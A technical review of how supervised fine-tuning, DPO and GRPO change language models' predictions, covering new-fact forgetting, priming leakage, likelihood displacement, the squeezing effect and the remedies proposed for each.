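*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that when a question is outside a model's knowledge, its wrong answers tend to resemble the responses attached to unfamiliar examples in the fine-tuning data. If those responses are confident, the model learns to answer other unfamiliar questions confidently, but if they are "I don't know", it can learn to give that response instead. We can therefore forecast the style of a model's errors by finding the unfamiliar examples and reading their answers. This does not predict which questions the model will stop answering correctly.

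Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied that loss of correct answers in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They asked the starting model each question repeatedly, with different example questions in the prompt. They classed a fact as known if the model always answered correctly and as unknown if it never did, and left out the rest. They then trained the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on other facts it had known before training.

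In the first one or two epochs (passes through the data), the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93%. Then it began to learn the unknown facts, and accuracy on the test facts fell by about 15 percentage points. When Kaplan and colleagues trained on known facts alone, accuracy finished at 95.8%, compared with 78.0% when they trained on known and unknown facts together, so the damage came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself. The main results are for a 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, but a larger Qwen model and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trends.

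This classification happens before training, so it can support a forecast. A dataset with many unknown facts will probably make the model less accurate if training continues long enough for the model to learn them. The amount of data matters too. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) fine-tuned five models on data with five levels of familiarity. Performance improved as the training set grew from 60 to 240 entries, but adding more data often reduced it significantly. With 1,920 entries, the results depended heavily on how well the model had known the facts before training.

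*Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites controlled studies that found the effect beyond short factual questions, in longer generated text and for individual claims in instruction data. It treats several remedies as approximations of fine-tuning only on what the model already knows. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* objects that most earlier experiments mixed different types of knowledge during training, and uses a controlled set-up to separate their effects.

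### Predicting which old facts will suffer

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the forgetting. The first is that SFT trains the model to answer whether or not it has learned the answer. The second is that new facts compete with old ones for limited storage. The third is that new facts interfere with old ones that have similar internal representations.

To distinguish between these explanations, they taught models which country each of a set of invented places belongs to. Some places had names made from pieces of real city names, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The models learned both kinds completely. With a million new facts, the city-like names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while the identifiers never reduced it by more than 4 points, however many the model learned. If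 the cause were a general habit of answering or a shortage of storage, both kinds of name should have reduced accuracy by similar amounts.

They then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each city-like name with pieces of random identifiers. Before training, they measured the average cosine similarity between the model's last-layer representations of each kind of name and those of real cities. They trained on 10,000 facts for each kind of name.

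| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities before training | Accuracy lost on real places (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The order matches perfectly, and this counts as a forecast because the similarity is computed from the starting weights. But with only four conditions, a random ordering would match one time in 24. The experimenters also built the names so that those most like real cities shared the most word pieces with them, so we can't tell from this result whether shared spelling or shared meaning causes the damage.

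Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory. It stores each fact by linking a key $k$, which represents the subject, to an output direction $u$, which represents the answer. One training step on a new fact with answer $a$ changes the logit of an answer $y$ to an old question by

$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

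where $\bar{u}$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. This is the one-step calculation with a particularly simple eNTK. The first inner product gives the push on each answer, and the second gives the similarity between the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the model towards saying that Milan is in Greece, in proportion to how similar the keys for Bergadena and Milan are. The model makes a mistake once the accumulated pushes exceed its original margin in favour of Italy.

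The theory also predicts that forgetting increases with the number of new facts multiplied by the average squared similarity. The last-layer similarities do not fit this prediction when the datasets differ in size. The product is at least 200,000 for a million random identifiers and at most 10,000 for 10,000 city-like names, so the identifiers should have caused more forgetting, but they caused less. Perhaps similarity should be measured after removing the features that all the names share, which would bring the identifiers' similarity closer to zero. Kaplan and colleagues describe their theory as qualitative and claim only that it predicts orderings.

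The theory also assumes that the keys stay fixed, but the representations of the real places changed during training, and changed most when the new names were city-like. Measured as one minus the cosine similarity with the original representation, the change was about 11% for city-like names and 5% for random identifiers.

The experimenters found two ways to reduce the forgetting. If the model does not need the new facts, training only its attention layers teaches it the answer format but almost none of those facts. Accuracy on the old facts then ended at 93.1%. If the model does need the new facts, self-distillation works better. This method first trains the model for one epoch on known facts and keeps a frozen copy, then penalises the model whenever its output probabilities move away from the copy's. It reduced the drop in accuracy on old facts from about 15 percentage points to 2, and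 the model learned nearly as many new facts. Penalising changes in the weights did not have this benefit. On Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, self-distillation reduced the drop from 7.4 percentage points to 1.7.

### Predicting which new texts will leak

In its vermilion experiments, *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* compared new texts to see which would spread furthest, rather than which old facts they would damage.

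The experimenters had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 1,320 short texts, with 110 for each of 12 keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. The texts ranged from simple true facts to words in random order. Each text had its own training run, in which it replaced one of the eight examples in 20 to 40 consecutive batches. The rest of each batch came from ordinary instruction data or Wikipedia. Afterwards the experimenters tested the model on prompts about the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is". They scored the leak, which they call priming, as the average ratio of the keyword's probability after training to its probability before:

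$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{test prompt})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{test prompt})}\right]$$

A ratio can make a small change in the probability of a rare event look large. If a keyword's probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the score is 100, but the model will still hardly ever write the word. The experimenters did confirm that keywords whose probability increased also appeared more often in generated text.

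They compared the logarithm of the score with eight measurements taken before training, including the text's length, its readability and the model's overall loss on it. The best predictor was the keyword's probability at its place in the training text. The lower this probability was, the more the keyword later leaked into other answers. Keywords with probabilities below about one in a thousand leaked, and those above it leaked very little. The pattern held for all 12 keywords and for three model families: PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama. Dividing by the keyword's earlier probability on the test prompts cannot explain the pattern, because all the texts for one keyword share the same prompts and starting model, and therefore the same denominators.

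This is a real forecast and needs only one forward pass. It predicts which texts will leak, whereas the similarity measured by Kaplan and colleagues predicts which existing knowledge new facts will damage. A complete forecast would need both. The spread also had limits, as a colour word leaked mostly into other prompts about colours and much less into prompts about countries or jobs.

The threshold might arise because unlikely keywords need more training. The log-probability of a keyword with a starting probability of 0.00001 must rise by about 11.5 to bring it close to certainty, compared with 2.3 for one that starts at a probability of 0.1, so the model receives strong pushes for longer. The first gradient step does not explain why the less likely keyword leaks a lot while the other barely leaks. Their residuals are almost −1 and −0.9, so the initial pushes differ by only about 11%.

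If that were right, the leak should grow in step with how well the model has memorised the text. The experimenters checked this over the first five gradient steps and found that the two grew together in PaLM-2, but not in Llama or Gemma. They can forecast the leak, but say they still don't understand the mechanism. Ren and Sutherland have an explanation, which they have not used to make forecasts.

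Three appearances of the text in training were enough to produce the relationship between keyword probability and leakage, even when the text appeared in only one of every 20 batches. The relationship was much weaker when the text was put in the prompt without any training.

To test whether the keyword's low probability causes the leak, the experimenters rewrote the 48 texts that had leaked most. Their "stepping-stone" method adds intermediate explanations that make the keyword more probable. The median leak fell by 75% in PaLM-2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts. Paraphrasing the texts or adding their logical consequences helped less. This is evidence that the keyword's low probability contributes to the leak, although rewriting a text also changes the rest of its gradient.

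The experimenters discovered the second remedy by accident. It discards the largest 8% of the parameter updates and keeps the rest. In PaLM-2 this cut the median leak by 96%, while the model remembered the text about as well as before and its predictions on Wikipedia did not get worse. Gemma and Llama gave similar results. When the experimenters kept only the largest 15% of updates, the model both learned the text and leaked the keyword. The largest updates therefore seem to cause most of the leak, while the smaller ones are enough to learn the text. Researchers could investigate this directly with gradient methods. The inner product of two gradients is a sum over the weights, so they could calculate how much of a forecast leak comes from the weights that training would change most.

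## Why can preference optimization make the preferred answer less likely?

Preference training is meant to make preferred answers more likely and rejected answers less likely, but during long runs of direct preference optimization (DPO) the preferred answers often become less likely too. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and defines it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while the training loss falls. The paper calls the displacement benign if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

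### The DPO loss and its two residuals

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 as a way to train on preferences without first building a separate reward model. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

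Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the model at the starting weights, and the constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to it. The margin $m$ measures how much larger the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected answers is under the model than under the reference.

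The loss depends only on this margin, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose the preferred answer starts with a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one with −52, and training takes them to −60 and −90. The margin rises from 0 to 28. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.06, although the preferred answer has become about 22,000 times less likely.

To put DPO into the one-step formula, Ren derives a residual for each answer:

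$$\mathcal{G}^{+} = \beta(1-a)\big(\pi(\cdot\mid\chi^+) - \mathbf{y}^+\big), \qquad \mathcal{G}^{-} = \beta(1-a)\big(\pi(\cdot\mid\chi^-) - \mathbf{y}^-\big), \qquad a = \sigma(\beta m)$$

As before, $\chi^+$ and $\chi^-$ are the prompt together with each answer, and the bold letters are target vectors. Leaving out the sums over tokens, the change in the log-probabilities of a test answer is

$$\Delta \log \pi(\chi_o) = -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(\chi_o)\big[\mathcal{K}(\chi_o,\chi^+)\,\mathcal{G}^+ - \mathcal{K}(\chi_o,\chi^-)\,\mathcal{G}^-\big] + O(\eta^2)$$

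The first term inside the square brackets is an SFT update on the preferred answer. The second is an SFT update on the rejected answer with its sign reversed, called a negative gradient.

The factor $\beta(1-a)$ acts as a separate learning rate for each pair. At the starting weights every margin is zero, so $a$ is 0.5 and the factor is the same for all pairs. As a pair's margin grows, its factor shrinks, falling from 0.05 to about 0.006 in the example above.

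Without this factor, the negative gradient would not fade as training succeeded. Unlike the entry for a target token in SFT, the entry for a rejected token grows in magnitude as training lowers the token's probability, from −0.5 at a probability of 0.5 to −0.99 at 0.01. The push against the token is therefore close to its maximum when the model would hardly ever produce it.

### The squeezing effect

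Ren studies the negative gradient first in a very small model. It has one prompt and single-token answers, and training changes only the last layer, so the features are fixed. If $p$ is the model's current probabilities, penalising the answer $y^-$ changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,p_i \quad (i \neq y^-), \qquad \Delta z_{y^-} = -\eta\,(1-p_{y^-})$$

where $\eta$ now includes the squared length of the feature vector. The penalty lowers the logit of the rejected answer and raises every other logit in proportion to that answer's probability. The answers that were already most likely receive the largest rises.

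Take four possible answers with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and a step size of 1:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After penalising D | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| After penalising A | 0.595 | 0.280 | 0.113 | 0.012 |

Penalising A raises the probability of all the other answers, but penalising D raises only A's. A gains 0.103 and D had only 0.01 to lose, so most of A's gain comes from B and C, which the update did not penalise. Ren and Sutherland call this movement of probability to the most likely answer the squeezing effect.

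The formula for the logits gives a simple rule for small steps. An answer that the update does not penalise gains if

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_{y^-}$$

The sum of squares is large when a few answers have most of the probability, and here it is 0.538. Penalising D sets the threshold at 0.528, and only A's probability exceeds that. Penalising A sets it at −0.162, which every answer's probability exceeds.

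In this model, a step of any size makes the penalised answer less likely and the most likely of the other answers more likely. Ren describes the remaining effects as trends. Likely answers tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it. The squeeze also tends to be stronger when the distribution is more peaked or when the penalised answer is less likely to begin with, because either change raises the threshold in the rule above.

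Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect with a three-class classifier in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained the classifier on class 0 for ten epochs to imitate SFT, then penalised class 1. Class 1 became less likely, as intended, but so did class 2, and only class 0 became more likely.

Likelihood displacement is the observed fall in the probability of preferred answers, and the squeezing effect is one proposed cause. Some work treats the two terms as names for the same phenomenon, but keeping them separate is clearer.

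### Why off-policy rejected answers are more dangerous

Preference datasets often contain off-policy answers, which other models or people wrote before training began. On-policy answers are sampled from the model being trained. A model mostly samples answers to which it gives a fairly high probability, but it may give an off-policy answer a tiny probability. Penalising an off-policy answer is therefore more like penalising D than A.

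Ren uses this to explain why on-policy versions of DPO often perform better than off-policy ones. Before training, a forecaster can estimate how strong the first squeeze will be from the starting model's probabilities for the rejected tokens and how concentrated its predictions are at those positions.

That measurement goes out of date as DPO succeeds, because DPO makes the rejected answers less likely. A dataset sampled from the model at the start can become effectively off-policy by the end unless the trainer keeps collecting new answers. Someone or something must then judge which of the new answers are better during training, which brings back much of the machinery that DPO was meant to remove.

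Training a model on its own answers doesn't always prevent displacement. Displacement still occurred when Razin and colleagues trained a model this way to refuse unsafe requests, because both answers in a pair were often refusals.

### What happens in long DPO runs

Ren tested the account on the small language models used in the SFT experiments. After ten epochs of SFT, he trained them further with off-policy DPO, which uses pairs collected before training. The gap between preferred and rejected answers kept widening, but after prolonged training both were becoming less likely. Other groups had already reported the same pattern.

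Most of the other texts Ren tracked also lost probability, and much faster than when SFT continued at the same learning rate. They included random and shuffled text unlike either answer in the pair. Similarity to the rejected answers would not easily explain this, so Ren takes it as a sign that preference optimization lowers the probability of almost all text.

To find where the lost probability went, Ren took the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred answer, given that answer's earlier words. The resulting sequence became steadily more likely during DPO, as did a sequence built the same way from unrelated text. These sequences may be ungrammatical, and they are not what the model would write on its own, because each token is chosen to follow another text's words rather than the sequence's own.

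The rise shows that the next-token predictions became more peaked. Squeezing would cause this, but so could other kinds of overconfidence. Stronger evidence for squeezing is that the most likely tokens gained probability while the preferred answers lost it, even though DPO was pushing those answers up.

Ren also links peaked predictions to degenerate answers, in which a model keeps repeating a phrase because its most likely next words lead back to it.

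Luo and colleagues tried to interfere with the effect by training GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B with sharpness-aware minimization, which calculates each update at nearby weights where the loss is higher. Compared with ordinary training, this made the preferred answers more likely, slowed the fall in the rejected answers' probability, and kept the most likely answers from becoming even more likely. The result fits the squeezing account, which they had used to predict it, but it is not decisive, because the method also improves ordinary supervised training, where there are no rejected answers.

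### An objection: paired updates cancel

DPO never applies a penalty on its own. It also raises the preferred answer, and Razin and colleagues argue that this changes the conclusion. In the small model with fixed features, both updates use the same probabilities $p$ and have the same strength, so the combined push on the logits is

$$(\mathbf{y}^+ - p) + (p - \mathbf{y}^-) = \mathbf{y}^+ - \mathbf{y}^-$$

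The two $p$ terms cancel, which removes the squeeze that the second one caused. If B is preferred and D rejected, a step of size 1 now gives A, B, C and D probabilities of about 0.523, 0.407, 0.067 and 0.003. B's probability doubles, and A's falls instead of rising.

Razin and colleagues prove that, in this model, training on one such pair in very small steps can never make the preferred answer less likely, however long it continues. The simplest form of the squeezing effect therefore can't explain the drop in likelihood it was meant to explain.

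Displacement occurs in real language models trained on one prompt with one-token answers. Razin and colleagues gave three models one epoch of SFT, then trained each with DPO on a single prompt asking whether the model agrees with a statement. They repeated this with ten different prompts. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over those runs.

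| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 |

In the last case, most of the probability moved to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. But training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely, and training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" led it to favour answers such as "No" and "Never".

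Their explanation is that training also changes the features. To widen the gap between two answers, DPO moves the features in the direction of the preferred token's vector (its row in the last layer's matrix) minus the rejected token's.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each answer's vector is a single number on a scale of agreement: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the features by an amount proportional to −1 − (−2) = 1. Moving them by 1 raises the logit of "Yes" by 1, lowers that of "No" by 1 and lowers that of "Never" by 2. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, as DPO requires, but only the logit of "Yes" rises. Training the last layer still pushes "No" up, so whether "No" becomes less likely depends on which effect is larger.

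This objection defeats a model with fixed features, but it does not defeat first-order forecasting. The gradient part of the eNTK already includes the effect of a small movement of the features. Write $g^+$ and $g^-$ for the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities with respect to all the weights. For a single pair under plain gradient descent, the forecast is

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+\mid x) \approx \eta\,\beta(1-a)\big(\|g^+\|^2 - \langle g^+, g^-\rangle\big)$$

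The preferred answer should lose probability if the inner product of its gradient $g^+$ and the rejected answer's gradient $g^-$ is larger than the squared length of $g^+$. This happens if the cosine similarity of the two gradients, multiplied by the length of $g^-$ relative to $g^+$, is greater than 1. For example, a cosine similarity of 0.4 is enough if $g^-$ is three times as long as $g^+$.

Such an imbalance seems likely after SFT on the preferred answers, because SFT leaves those answers with small residuals and so tends to shorten their gradients. Unlikely rejected answers keep large residuals. Displacement can therefore come from similar answers, unequal gradients or both. Razin and colleagues use a related calculation to score how similar the answers in each pair are before training.

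*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reviews another explanation, based on averages instead of particular gradients. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is never negative. For answers sampled from the reference model, the average change in log-probability equals minus this divergence. Any change to the model therefore makes the reference model's answers less likely on average. In the four-answer example, penalising D lowers their average log-probability by 0.035, even though A becomes more likely.

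After SFT on the preferred answers, those answers may closely resemble samples from the reference model, so we should expect their probability to fall somewhat. But a fall under DPO is not inevitable, because the preferred answers in a dataset are not a random sample from the reference model. Razin and colleagues found that preferred answers became more likely when training used only the pairs whose two answers were least similar by the researchers' measure. They also found displacement in models that had not gone through SFT. We also can't tell from the average whether the probability will move to a good answer or a bad one.

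### A reply: answers diverge after a few words

Ren accepts that a single pair of one-token updates cancels the squeeze, but replies that most answers have many tokens and the two updates soon stop sharing a context. Suppose the preferred answer begins "I think" and the rejected one "I don't believe". The context is still the same when the model predicts the first word that differs, "think" or "don't". After that, the model learns to continue "I think" with the rest of the preferred answer and to avoid continuing "I don't" with "believe". The features in these two contexts differ, so the updates no longer cancel completely.

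Suppose the feature vectors of two such contexts each have length 1 and their inner product is 0.2, and the model gives our four answers the same probabilities in both contexts. DPO raises B in the preferred context and lowers D in the rejected one, again with steps of size 1. In the rejected context, A now rises from 0.70 to 0.76 and B falls from 0.20 to 0.18, so most of the squeeze has returned.

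B still rises in its own context, to 0.49, so this one pair would not make the preferred answer less likely. Ren therefore relies on accumulation. Three forces act on a preferred answer in his account:

- Training on the answer itself pushes it up strongly.
- The rejected answer to the same prompt pushes it down, but usually less strongly.
- The rejected answers to all the other prompts each squeeze it slightly, and over a large dataset these effects add up.

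The third force grows during training because the rejected answers become less likely, which strengthens the squeeze.

Ren argues that the preferred answers to other prompts don't cancel this force, even though the same eNTK carries their influence, because the two kinds of update accumulate differently. Preferred answers raise many different tokens, which spreads the probability out, whereas each penalty on a rejected answer raises whichever tokens are already most likely. The earlier SFT stage also leaves the preferred answers with smaller residuals than the rejected ones.

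To test accumulation, Ren used a two-gram model, which predicts each token from the one before it. The model had 16 tokens with random, fixed features, and he trained it on random sequences of equal length. Its predictions became flatter when he trained only on preferred sequences, and noticeably more peaked when he added rejected sequences with updates of equal strength. The most likely token sometimes changed during training, so the probability did not all go to one token.

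The experiment shows that pairing does not keep predictions balanced, even with fixed features, but it is weaker evidence that squeezing is the reason. The sequences were random, so by chance some tokens would be preferred more often than rejected after a given token, which alone would make the predictions more peaked. The updates also lacked DPO's factor $\beta(1-a)$, which shrinks the update once the model has separated a pair. Ren's reply and Razin and colleagues' account are compatible, since the features can change while squeezing accumulates across contexts. Neither set of experiments measures how much each effect contributes in an ordinary DPO run.

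### Training on both answers first

If very unlikely rejected answers cause the problem, one remedy is to make them more likely before DPO begins. Ren trains on both the preferred and the rejected answers during SFT, then runs DPO as usual. DPO then penalizes answers that already have a reasonable probability, so the penalties are more like the one on A in the four-answer example.

Ren trained one model on both the preferred and rejected answers and another with ordinary SFT, for two epochs each, and then gave both models the same DPO training. ChatGPT and Claude 3 compared the two models' responses and chose the more helpful one. The table shows how often each judge chose the model that had trained on both answers.

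| Epochs of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

The new method did slightly worse before DPO, as expected, since it had taught the model to give inferior answers. It did better after DPO, most clearly after four epochs. The size of the improvement varied by judge, and with Claude as the judge, the result after two epochs was close to a tie.

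The log-probabilities changed as the squeezing account predicts. Other answers lost probability more slowly during DPO, and the probability of the sequence of most likely tokens dropped sharply when DPO began, rather than rising. Both models still produced some degenerate text, although the new method reduced the problem.

DPO may not fully undo what the model learned from the rejected answers. This matters little if those answers are only slightly worse than the preferred ones, but much more if they contain dangerous instructions or private information. Ren suggests training on a variety of acceptable answers instead, so that the model's predictions are less peaked when DPO starts. Another option is to cut the rejected answers into short pieces or remove the sensitive parts before training on them.

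Luo and colleagues' method avoids this risk because it changes the optimizer and leaves the data unchanged. They use a version that disturbs only the output layer and adds about 2 to 3% to the training time. On Anthropic-HH, the method increased how often a GPT-5-mini judge preferred Pythia-2.8B's answers to the dataset's preferred answers from 56.4% to 60.5%. On a summarisation dataset, the rate rose from 34.8% to 36.6%, but disturbing the layer ten times as much reduced it to 29.9%.

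A third approach weakens the penalty on answers that the model already considers unlikely. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, apply it to vision-language models, which answer questions about images or describe them. They argue that DPO's own factor fades too late, leaving a substantial push against rejected answers that are already fairly unlikely. They therefore multiply the rejected answer's part of the margin by

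$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar{\ell}(y^-) - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\bar{\ell}(y^-)$ is the rejected answer's average log-probability per token. The weight is one half when this average equals the chosen floor, and approaches zero as it falls below the floor. The constant $\tau$ sets how quickly this happens. Before this stage, they run a modified form of SFT that is meant to prevent overconfidence, and they take most of the rejected answers in the second stage from the model itself.

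With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a vision-language model from Alibaba, the full method scored 142.6 on CIDEr, a measure of how closely image captions match human ones, compared with 136.9 for ordinary DPO. On MMMU, a test of questions about images from many subjects, accuracy was 74.6% compared with 71.1%. All four figures are averages over five runs. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the weight, based on experiments that removed parts of the method. The results suggest that models much larger than Ren's also benefit little from training on very unlikely rejected answers, though better scores alone don't show that the preferred answers stopped losing probability.

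## What do the same calculations predict for reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, training penalises answers that the model itself wrote, so they are on-policy. This should weaken the squeezing effect, which is strongest when a penalty falls on an answer the model would hardly ever produce. But the one-step formula predicts that penalising wrong answers can keep down the probability of correct answers that share steps with them, and on-policy sampling does not prevent this.

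### How GRPO scores answers

DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) with its DeepSeekMath model and later used it to train DeepSeek-R1. For each question, GRPO samples several answers from the model, gives each a reward $r_n$, and standardises the rewards within the group:

$$A_n = \frac{r_n - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

The result, $A_n$, is the answer's advantage. GRPO uses the group's average reward to estimate how much reward to expect, whereas PPO, an older method, trains a second network for this.

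On maths questions the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six are correct, these become 0.58 and −1.73. The advantages in a group always add up to zero. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

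GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, and it limits how far one update can move the model. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, leave these limits out of their analysis, because they matter little when the answers are freshly sampled. What remains is a weighted sum of SFT updates, with negative weights for the wrong answers. The forecast for token $m$ of a correct answer $o$ is

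$$\Delta \log \pi(y_{o,m}) \approx \frac{\eta}{L}\sum_{n,l} A_n\,\langle g_{o,m},\, g_{n,l}\rangle$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of a token's log-probability, $L$ is the number of tokens in the whole group, and the sum covers every token $l$ of every answer $n$. A token in a wrong answer lowers the probability of a token in a correct one if their gradients have a positive inner product.

### Wrong answers that are mostly right

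One question Deng and colleagues used is how many of the prime numbers below 30 are odd. The answer is 9. In one wrong answer, the model lists the primes correctly but omits 29 when selecting the odd ones, and concludes that there are 8. GRPO penalises the whole answer, including the correct list, which also appears in the correct answers.

If all eight answers to a question contain the same step in the same context, their advantages add up to zero, so the pushes on that step cancel and it becomes no more likely. If only two answers are correct, and the step appears in one of them and in all six wrong ones, the advantages of those seven answers add up to 1.73 − 3.46 = −1.73, and the correct answer loses probability at that step.

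Deng and colleagues use the term lazy likelihood displacement for cases where the log-probability of correct answers falls or rises only very slightly. To measure it, they sampled eight answers to each question and kept the questions that had both correct and wrong answers. For each of these questions, they made a single GRPO update, recorded the average change in the log-probability of its correct answers, and reset the weights before the next question.

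In a 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model, correct answers to many questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, became less likely. In two Qwen models tested on the MATH dataset, the likelihood of correct answers to many questions barely changed. Removing the penalties for wrong answers made the rise in the likelihood of correct answers several times larger for many of the worst-affected questions. The wrong answers to those questions were often nearly correct, or correct but in the wrong format. In one case, the DeepSeek model found the correct answer several times but kept checking its work until it reached its length limit.

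Such a shortfall may not be a fault. GRPO is meant to make correct answers more common than wrong ones, and raising the probability of a step that appears equally often in both doesn't help. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B without any penalties lowered its average score on five maths benchmarks from 41.1% to 39.8%. For some questions, penalties even made the probability of correct answers rise more.

### Scoring the influence of each token

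Calculating a gradient for every token would take too much computing, so Deng and colleagues approximate the inner product. In Ren's notation, slightly simplified, it becomes

$$\langle g_{o,m},\, g_{n,l}\rangle \approx \langle \mathbf{e}_{o,m}-\pi_{o,m},\; \mathbf{e}_{n,l}-\pi_{n,l}\rangle\;\langle h_{o,m},\, h_{n,l}\rangle$$

The vector $\mathbf{e}$ is 1 for the token the model wrote and 0 for all others, $\pi$ is the model's probabilities at that point, and $h$ is the final-layer hidden state. The score is therefore the similarity of the two residuals multiplied by the similarity of the two hidden states.

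For example, suppose a correct and a wrong answer reach similar points, where the inner product of the hidden states is 0.9. At both points, the model gives "prime" a probability of 0.6, "odd" 0.3 and "even" 0.1. If both answers continue with "prime", each residual vector is (0.4, −0.3, −0.1). The inner product of the residuals is 0.26, so the score is 0.26 × 0.9 = 0.23. With an advantage of −0.58, penalising this shared step pushes the correct answer down by 0.14, before multiplying by the learning rate and dividing by $L$. If the wrong answer departs from the correct one by continuing with "odd", the score is −0.40 and the penalty pushes the correct answer up by 0.23. If the model already gave "prime" a probability of 0.99, penalising the shared step would have almost no effect.

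This approximation keeps the representation part of the eNTK and drops the gradient part. To derive it, Deng and colleagues treat the hidden state in each context as a separate adjustable quantity, so an update in one context cannot change the features in another. They also assume that no two answers begin with the same token, although in the primes example the correct and wrong answers both begin "To determine". Finally, they drop the term for the output vectors of the answers' first tokens, which explained displacement in the one-token DPO runs. Because of these simplifications, the score needs an experimental test.

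### Forecasting which questions fall short

For that test, they added up the token scores to get a single number for each question. This number rises when the wrong answers resemble the correct ones and falls when the correct answers resemble one another. They ranked the questions by this number before the update, ranked them again by how little the correct answers gained from the update, and counted how many questions appeared near the top of both rankings.

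| Model | Questions ranked | Overlap in top 10 | Random | Overlap in top 15 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.5B | 57 (from 100 AIME questions) | 50% | 17.5% | 75% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 47 (from MATH) | 60% | 21.3% | 75% | 31.9% |

The 75% figures must be approximate, since 11 out of 15 questions would be 73%. A random ranking would match the top-10 result about 1% of the time for the DeepSeek model and 0.3% of the time for the Qwen model, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

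A random ranking is an easy baseline to beat, though. The score and the measured change are both totals over tokens, so some of the agreement could come from answer length. Comparing the score with rankings by answer length, or by the share of correct answers, would show how much the hidden states add to the prediction.

The test also measures the change after one update from the same weights used to compute the score, where a first-order forecast should be most accurate. It shows that the approximation keeps enough information to find the affected questions, but not that a ranking made before training would still hold after hundreds of updates.

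### Reducing the penalty on shared steps

Deng and colleagues also used the token scores during training. They flagged tokens in wrong answers that had a large harmful influence on the correct ones, and reduced the penalty on those tokens by an amount that depended on the share of correct answers. When half the answers were correct, the flagged tokens received no penalty, and when a quarter were correct, they received half the usual penalty. On every question in single-update tests, removing the penalty from flagged tokens raised the probability of the correct answers more than ordinary GRPO did. Removing it from the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped much less.

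The improvement in benchmark scores was modest. The table gives the average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with reduced penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training questions | 37.8% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.9% | 36.3% |

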